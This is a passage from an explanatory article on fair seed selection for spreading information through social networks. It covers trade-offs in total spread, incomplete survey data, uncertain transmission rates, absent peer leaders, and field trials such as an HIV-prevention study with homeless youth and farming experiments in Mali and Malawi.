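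The figures also depend on the assumed ties. In a group of 693 people, a 10% chance of a tie gives each person about 69 contacts. At p = 0.25, each newly informed person would tell about 17 others, so one seed would reach nearly the whole group. If the chance of a tie were close to 0%, the group would depend almost entirely on its own seeds and on outsiders. Much of the curve may therefore come from a few numbers based on 14 interviews. The curve shows that the loss in total spread can be large in a town like this, but not how large it would be in Sitka.

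### What makes fairness expensive

When a campaign moves a seed to a neglected group, it loses the people that seed would have added elsewhere. In the example network, replacing A2 with B1 loses 3 people and gains 2, a net loss of 1. Several features of a network can make the net loss large relative to the total spread.

In simulations by Rahmattalabi and colleagues, the loss in total spread depended most on how unequally connected the groups were. They used three groups of 100 people. The chance that two members of the same group were connected was 6% in the first group and 3% in the second, and they raised it gradually from 0% to 6% in the third. The loss was smallest when the third group's chance was also 3%, and the differences in connection changed the loss by up to 25%.

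Reaching a tiny group can greatly reduce total spread if the group needs its own seeds, because a seed that informs only its members can't add many people. In tests by Rui and colleagues, losses were highest in the protein and enzyme networks, where the smallest groups made up 3% and 2% of the network. But a small group size alone doesn't necessarily cause a large loss. When Rahmattalabi and colleagues made one group up to nine times as large as the other, the loss stayed below 4%. Their networks were sparse, and members of the smaller group averaged only 0.5 contacts within it.

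The price of fairness is higher when a group has few ties to the rest of the network, because its members are less likely to hear from seeds outside the group. If we add a tie between A1 and B1 to the example network, maximin chooses A2 and B1 as seeds, and information can travel from B1 through A1 to A1's contacts. The price of fairness falls slightly, from 7/6 to 8/7, and the lowest group coverage rises from 33% to 42%.

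The percentage of ties that cross between groups can be a misleading guide to how much spread is lost. In the Vermont network, only 12% of ties connect staff with students, yet maximin reduced total spread by less than 2%. Staff are a small share of a dense network, so each still has about 26 student contacts on average. A campaign can learn more by dividing the number of ties leading into each group by the group's size.

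Fairness reduces total spread more when the budget is small, because the first few seeds are usually major hubs and giving one up loses a lot of spread. As the budget grows, each additional seed adds less, so moving some of them loses less. On the protein network, the loss fell from 22% with 10 seeds to 15% with 50, and it also fell in Sitka. But on the Santa Cruz network grouped by role, the loss from Rui and colleagues' uniform variant rose from 3% to 10% as the budget grew, because it kept choosing half its seeds for the staff.

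The true price of fairness cannot be below 1, because it is measured against the best possible choice of seeds. The cases in which diverse seeds raise total reach compare them with a rule that ignores overlap.

### Showing the choice to whoever must decide

Rahmattalabi and colleagues suggest offering decision-makers a menu of compromises, which they can compare without understanding the mathematics. The menu should give numbers of people, since few readers can picture a price of fairness of 1.56 or an exponent of −2. For each option, it should show how many people are informed in total and in each group, and the lowest coverage in any group, with intervals from new simulations. The organisers can leave out the seeds' names so that nobody chooses a compromise because it favours people they know.

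An option should be left off the menu if another option informs more people in every group. In the example network, this rule removes A2 and B2, because A1 and B1 inform more people in both groups. A curve that plots only the gap between groups against the loss in total spread would keep A2 and B2, since they have the smallest gap. Plotting the lowest group coverage against the loss avoids this mistake.

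Describing each step along the curve as an exchange also helps the decision-maker. Replacing A2 with B1 means that two more people in group B hear the information and three fewer in group A do. The decision-maker can then ask whether the information is worth more to group B, which depends on what each group already knows and what it stands to lose.

The menu should include at least one larger budget, because adding a seed may be easier than agreeing on a trade-off between total spread and fairness. With a third seed, the example campaign could keep A1 and A2 and add B1, informing 9 people, including half of group B. If training one more person costs little, this is better than either two-seed option.

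The organisers should also repeat the calculation for several plausible values of p. In the pair-and-star network, the price of fairness is 11 at p = 0.01 and 92 at p = 0.1. If the ranking of the options changes within the plausible range, the decision-maker needs to know that too.

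## Working with real people: incomplete data and field results

Fair methods for choosing seeds assume that the campaign knows every tie, everyone's group and the chance p that people pass the information on. They also assume that everyone chosen takes part. In practice a campaign has to estimate or guess most of this, and its mistakes may affect some groups more than others.

### Ties that a survey misses

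In *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention*, Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020) report that Facebook was a poor source of data on the ties among homeless young people. Some didn't use it, and many who did weren't Facebook friends with the people they met at the drop-in centre. Social workers had to interview the young people instead, which often took a week or more.

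Interviews also miss ties, and not at random. For example, people may forget contacts outside their usual circle or avoid mentioning a relationship that others disapprove of. In *Simulating systematic bias in attributed social networks*, Stamm, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2020) deleted ties from networks with two groups and then ranked people by how many ties they had left. Deleting ties uniformly at random did not affect the minority's share of the top ranks, but deleting particular kinds of ties could greatly raise or lower it.

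A survey that misses some ties can make equally connected groups look unequal. Suppose 20% of 1,000 people belong to a minority and any two people have a 5% chance of a tie. Everyone then has about 50 contacts, but minority members have about 40 in the other group, while majority members have about 10. If the survey misses 30% of the ties between groups, minority members seem to have 38 contacts and majority members 47, so a campaign that picks the best-connected people would favor the majority. If the survey misses 30% of the ties within groups instead, the two figures swap.

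In a small network, even uniform errors can hurt a small group. If a survey of the example network misses each tie with probability one half, B1 seems to have no contacts one time in four, compared with one time in 64 for A1. If the survey misses only B1's two ties, the welfare objective at a = 0.5 gives the second seed to A2 instead of B1, and group B hears nothing.

Whether missing ties give a group too much or too little also depends on the definition of fairness. Under maximin, a group with missing ties looks harder to reach than it is, so it may get more seeds than it needs. Under diversity constraints, it may get too little, because it seems able to inform fewer of its members on its own. If B1's ties are missing, for example, the constraint for one seed entitles group B to one informed person instead of two.

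Stamm and colleagues note that a single observation of a network is generally not enough to correct such errors without strong assumptions. Shen, MacDonald and Kolaczyk (2025), in *Minority Representation in Network Rankings*, propose a correction that uses repeated observations. If a tie appears in one survey but not in another, the second survey missed it. A campaign can make a rough version of this correction from one round of interviews, since two people can each report the tie between them. If the second person confirms 80% of the ties within groups but only 60% of those between groups, people probably leave out about 20% of within-group ties and 40% of between-group ties. This assumes that the two people's omissions are independent. If both hide the relationship, it never appears in the data and the estimate is too low.

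Building trust can reduce the amount of missing contact data. Wilder and colleagues found that young people were much more willing to name their contacts once researchers explained how they would use the answers.

### Choosing seeds from part of a network

Wilder and colleagues built a system called CHANGE that needs interviews with only about 20% of the participants. It picks half of the interviewees at random and then one random contact of each, because people with many ties are more likely to be someone's contact.

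This saves work but can miss a small group, because people's contacts tend to be in their own group. In the example network, interviewing two random people and one contact of each would include nobody from group B 55% of the time. A campaign concerned about fairness should choose the random interviewees separately within each group.

Another approach does without individual ties. Mesner, Levina and Zhu (2023), in *Fair Information Spread on Social Networks with Community Structure*, fit a model in which the chance of a tie depends on the two people's communities and on how sociable each person is. The campaign can estimate these figures from a partly observed network or ask experts for them. The algorithm then looks for the seeds that maximize

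coverage of the whole population + λ · H,

where H measures how evenly coverage is divided among the communities. H is the entropy of their shares, scaled to equal 1 when all have the same coverage. Like exact parity, it can level down. With exact spreads in the example network, any λ above about 1 replaces B1 with one of its contacts. The method also estimates spread by adding up the chances of hearing from different people, which overstates coverage where someone has many informed contacts.

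Quotas can need even less information. One version of the method in *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* uses only the share of possible ties that exist within and between groups. In the earlier example with 500 people in each group, if a survey missed a third of the ties within group B, the formula would give 20 seeds to group A and 80 to group B, instead of 26 and 74. Group B's average score would then be 0.15 higher than group A's. With equal shares of seeds it would be 0.60 lower, so quotas based on even a seriously incomplete survey would remove most of the gap.

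A campaign could also skip the survey and spend the money on more seeds. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, cited by Wilder and colleagues, found that in some network models, recruiting slightly more people at random may be better than mapping the network. The campaign should draw people at random within each group, because ten people drawn from the whole population would include nobody from a group that makes up 5% of it about 60% of the time.

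### An unknown chance of passing the information on

Methods that learn p from data typically need hundreds of cascades on the same network, but one round of a health programme takes months. Wilder and colleagues therefore consider all values of p from 0 to 1. For each value, they divide the spread of a seed set by the best spread possible at that value, then seek the seeds with the highest minimum ratio. Without the division, the smallest p would always be the worst case. Their algorithm chooses seeds at random, using probabilities that guarantee an average ratio of at least about 40% of the best achievable, even at the least favourable p.

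The same ratio would work with the lowest group coverage in place of total spread. Sometimes the choice of seeds doesn't depend on p. In the example network, maximin and the welfare objective at a = 0.5 select A1 and B1 for every p between 0 and 1. But p mattered more in the cascade tests of seed quotas, where a limit on unequal access left a large gap in some networks at p = 0.05 but in none at p = 0.01.

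Trying different values of one common p doesn't show what happens if p differs between groups. If people in group B pass the information on with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, B1 informs 1.2 people instead of 2, and the group's coverage falls from 50% to 30%. *Hyperparametric Robust and Dynamic Influence Maximization* (2024) lets the probabilities depend on people's characteristics and looks for seeds that do well under uncertainty, but its goal is total spread. Planners who want fairness should at least simulate their chosen seeds with a lower p in each group in turn.

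### Missing or wrong group labels

In their 2022 survey, Saxena and colleagues noted that every fair method for social networks used people's group or community membership, although online profiles often don't include attributes such as gender. People may also report attributes such as sexual orientation or HIV status inaccurately.

Wrong group labels usually make a gap in coverage look smaller. Suppose information reaches 40% of the 800 people in one group and 20% of the 200 people in another. If one person in ten has the wrong label, the measured figures are 39% and 26%, so the gap appears to be 13 points instead of 20. A campaign could therefore appear to meet its limit on the gap when the true gap exceeds it.

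An organization can measure coverage without knowing everyone's group. It can ask a random sample of people, in confidence, which group they belong to, and estimate each group's coverage from its members in the sample. If it uses reverse-reachable sets, it can take these people as the targets. The estimates will be biased if the people who decline to answer are harder to reach.

Some studies infer labels instead. *Effects of higher-order interactions and homophily on information access inequality* repeats some of its simulations with gender labels from two commercial services, GenderAPI and genderize.io. A campaign that relies on inferred labels should repeat its check with labels from another source.

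Two methods do not need group labels. Mesner and colleagues divide people into communities according to their ties. Liu (2023), in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*, measures inequality using homophily, without assigning anyone to a group. In Liu's experiments, including one on access to information, this method reduced inequality between protected groups even though the algorithm was not given their labels.

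Both methods depend on the groups clustering in the network, so they could miss a minority whose members are scattered evenly through it. Communities may also be the wrong groups to compare. In the example network, the four clusters would become four communities, and no pair of seeds could reach them all, so every pair would get the same maximin score. These methods can help choose seeds, but a sample of real labels is still the best way to check the result.

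### Seeds who do not take part

Wilder and colleagues found that many of the young people they invited to become peer leaders never came to the training. Some had no money for the bus or were under arrest. The researchers assumed a 50% chance of attendance and invited people in several rounds, choosing whom to invite next after seeing who had already come.

Even when a campaign invites people fairly, it can train too few from one group if attendance differs between groups. Suppose it invites 15 people from group A and 5 from group B, in proportion to their population. If 80% of those invited from group A and 40% from group B attend, 12 people from A and 2 from B become seeds, and group B's share falls from 25% to 14%. Later rounds should therefore replace absent people with others from the same group, and the campaign should pay for transport to the training.

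If people who drop out can't be replaced, the campaign has to allow for absences when it first chooses whom to train. *Exploring Algorithmic Fairness in Robust Graph Covering Problems* (Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for suicide prevention and landslide warnings, where trained monitors watch over their direct contacts. A person is covered if at least one of their contacts is an available monitor. The campaign chooses I monitors so that at least a share W of every group is covered, no matter which J of them are absent. Binary search finds the highest W that the algorithm can guarantee.

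Greedy selection loses its usual guarantee here because worst-case coverage is not submodular. If one monitor may be absent (J = 1), a single monitor guarantees no coverage, but adding a second can guarantee some. Without ties between groups, each group needs at least J + 1 monitors of its own to be guaranteed any coverage, so the two groups in the example network would need four monitors in total when J = 1.

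The problem is NP-hard, so the researchers solve a cautious approximation with an integer program. The program prepares K lists of people to count as covered. For any set of absences, at least one list must contain only people who still have an available monitor. The coverage it calculates is therefore always achieved, but it may be less than the best possible, and the shortfall has no fixed percentage limit. The program has (N + 1)ᴷ cases for N people, or about six million for 182 people and K = 3, the largest K they used.

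Researchers tested the method on five networks of 95 to 182 homeless young people in Los Angeles, grouped by race. In one network, an existing method that ignores fairness guaranteed coverage to 70% of white people but only 36% of Black people. In another, the fair method raised the guaranteed coverage of Hispanic people, the worst-off group, from 33% to 44%. Coverage there also rose for two other groups but fell from 95% to 85% for people of mixed race.

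The table gives averages over the five networks.

| Absences allowed for | Gain for the worst-off group, a third of people as monitors | Loss of total coverage | Gain for the worst-off group, a seventh as monitors | Loss of total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 points | 0.3% | 12.2 points | 0.1% |
| 1 | 14.6 points | 1.9% | 11.4 points | 2.5% |
| 3 | 11.0 points | 3.1% | 11.4 points | 3.2% |
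| 5 | 10.0 points | 4.0% | 6.4 points | 4.0% |

Fairness reduces total coverage more when monitors may be absent, because small groups then need spare monitors. The true loss may be somewhat larger than the table shows, since the rows with absences compare the method with a greedy result instead of the best possible one. The tests also allowed for at most five absences among 13 to 60 monitors, far fewer than the half that Wilder and colleagues expected. The model counts only direct contacts, so it suits monitoring better than spreading information by word of mouth.

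### What field trials have measured

Wilder and colleagues tested CHANGE with 713 homeless young people at three drop-in centres in a large US city. The trial had three arms: peer leaders chosen by CHANGE, peer leaders with the most contacts (the standard method in public health), and no peer leaders. Each centre ran all three arms at least six months apart, with different young people each time. About 15% of participants trained as peer leaders and then spent three months encouraging their contacts to use condoms and take regular HIV tests.

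The outcomes were self-reported sex without a condom in the previous month. The table gives odds ratios relative to the arm without peer leaders, adjusted for earlier behaviour and demographic differences. A ratio below 1 means lower odds of this behaviour than in that arm, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| Outcome | CHANGE | People with the most contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom | 0.69 (0.49–0.98) | 0.80 (0.55–1.17) |
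| Vaginal sex without a condom | 0.78 (0.57–1.04) | 0.88 (0.62–1.23) |

Only the first result for CHANGE was statistically significant at the 5% level. This is evidence that CHANGE reduced one risky behaviour, but only weak evidence that it works better than choosing the people with the most contacts. The intervals for the two methods overlap almost completely, and each arm had only three separate groups of young people. A quarter of participants missed both follow-up surveys, though missing them was not associated with earlier risk behaviour.

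The trial provides little evidence about fairness. CHANGE is designed to maximize total spread and has no fairness constraint. The surveys recorded race, gender identity and sexual orientation, but the published analysis uses them only as control variables and gives no results by group. In simulations on networks from the same setting, greedy selection often neglected small groups, so the average could have improved in the trial even if one group gained nothing. No published field trial appears to have tested seeds chosen by a fairness-constrained method.

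Two experiments with farmers come closest to testing fair influence maximization in the field. *Diffusion of Agricultural Information within Social Networks* (Beaman and Dillon, 2017) describes the first, in Mali, which gave information about composting to people chosen in one of three ways: at random, by number of contacts, or by betweenness, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between others. Markus Goldstein, an economist at the World Bank, reports that the three methods were equally efficient overall, but women knew significantly less in the villages that used betweenness than in the others. Women had smaller networks on average. The result is evidence that choosing people by network position can widen a gap between groups without spreading more information overall.

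The other experiment resembles a seed quota. In *Gender Gaps in Technology Diffusion*, Ben Yishay, Jones and colleagues assigned either men or women in 142 Malawian villages to learn about a new farming technology and persuade others to adopt it. Villagers paid less attention to the women's message, but the women performed as well as the men. J-PAL's *Gender Gaps in the Diffusion of Agricultural Technology in Malawi* adds that women were as good as men at learning and retaining the information. A quota for women therefore need not make a campaign less effective, at least in a setting like this one.

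### Hearing is not the same as benefiting

Coverage measures how many people receive information, but receiving it may not change what they do. *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering and colleagues, 2016) followed 62 young people, 38 of whom remained after three months. At one month, 72% said they had talked to a peer leader about HIV prevention. The share who had taken an HIV test in the previous six months rose from 58% at the start to 82% at one month and was 76% at three. Condom use hardly changed, from 64% to 66%, so the conversations may have affected testing but not condom use.

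The benefit can also differ between groups, for example if one group has no clinic nearby. Suppose everyone in group A who hears the information can act on it, but only half of those who hear it in group B can. With A1 and B1 as seeds, 33% of group A and 25% of group B benefit, so group B is worse off despite its higher coverage. A campaign with evidence of such differences can multiply each group's coverage by its chance of benefiting before selecting seeds. Each group's objective remains submodular. But extra seeds may help group B less than a clinic would.

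### Using protected attributes to choose seeds

The maximin rule of Tsang and colleagues is based on the legal idea of disparate impact, but US law also restricts disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of an attribute such as race or sex. Reducing disparate impact can involve disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of their racial pattern, although the city said it feared a disparate-impact claim.

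That case concerned employment, and it doesn't settle whether a health campaign may consider race when it chooses peer leaders. The question matters more when seeds receive something of value. Peer leaders in the trial by Wilder and colleagues could earn up to $200 for attending the training and seven check-in sessions.

The methods also use attributes in different ways. Under a quota, a person's group can determine whether they may be a seed. Maximin and the welfare objective let anyone be a seed, but they use group labels to count who receives the information, and those counts affect which seeds are chosen. A disparity check after plain greedy selection uses labels only for measurement. Quotas probably carry the greatest legal risk, but the risk depends on the country, the attribute and the kind of organisation, so a campaign should take legal advice before it collects the labels.

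### A checklist for judging a claim of fair seeding

1. Find the exact definition of fairness, including any tolerance or rounding, and confirm that the organisers chose it before they saw the seeds.
2. Look for each group's coverage, with intervals from new cascades. A small gap alone may mean that few people heard in any group.
3. Compare the seeds with plain greedy selection and at least one other fair choice at the same budget. Reject them if another choice would serve every group better.
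4. Check that any guarantee applies to this number of seeds and groups.
5. Find out how the organisers collected ties and labels, and whether the result holds when they vary the errors by group.
6. Check that the result holds for several values of p, including different values for different groups.
7. Count the seeds who took part, not the people invited.
8. Separate simulated coverage from measured knowledge or behaviour, and look for the measured results in each group.
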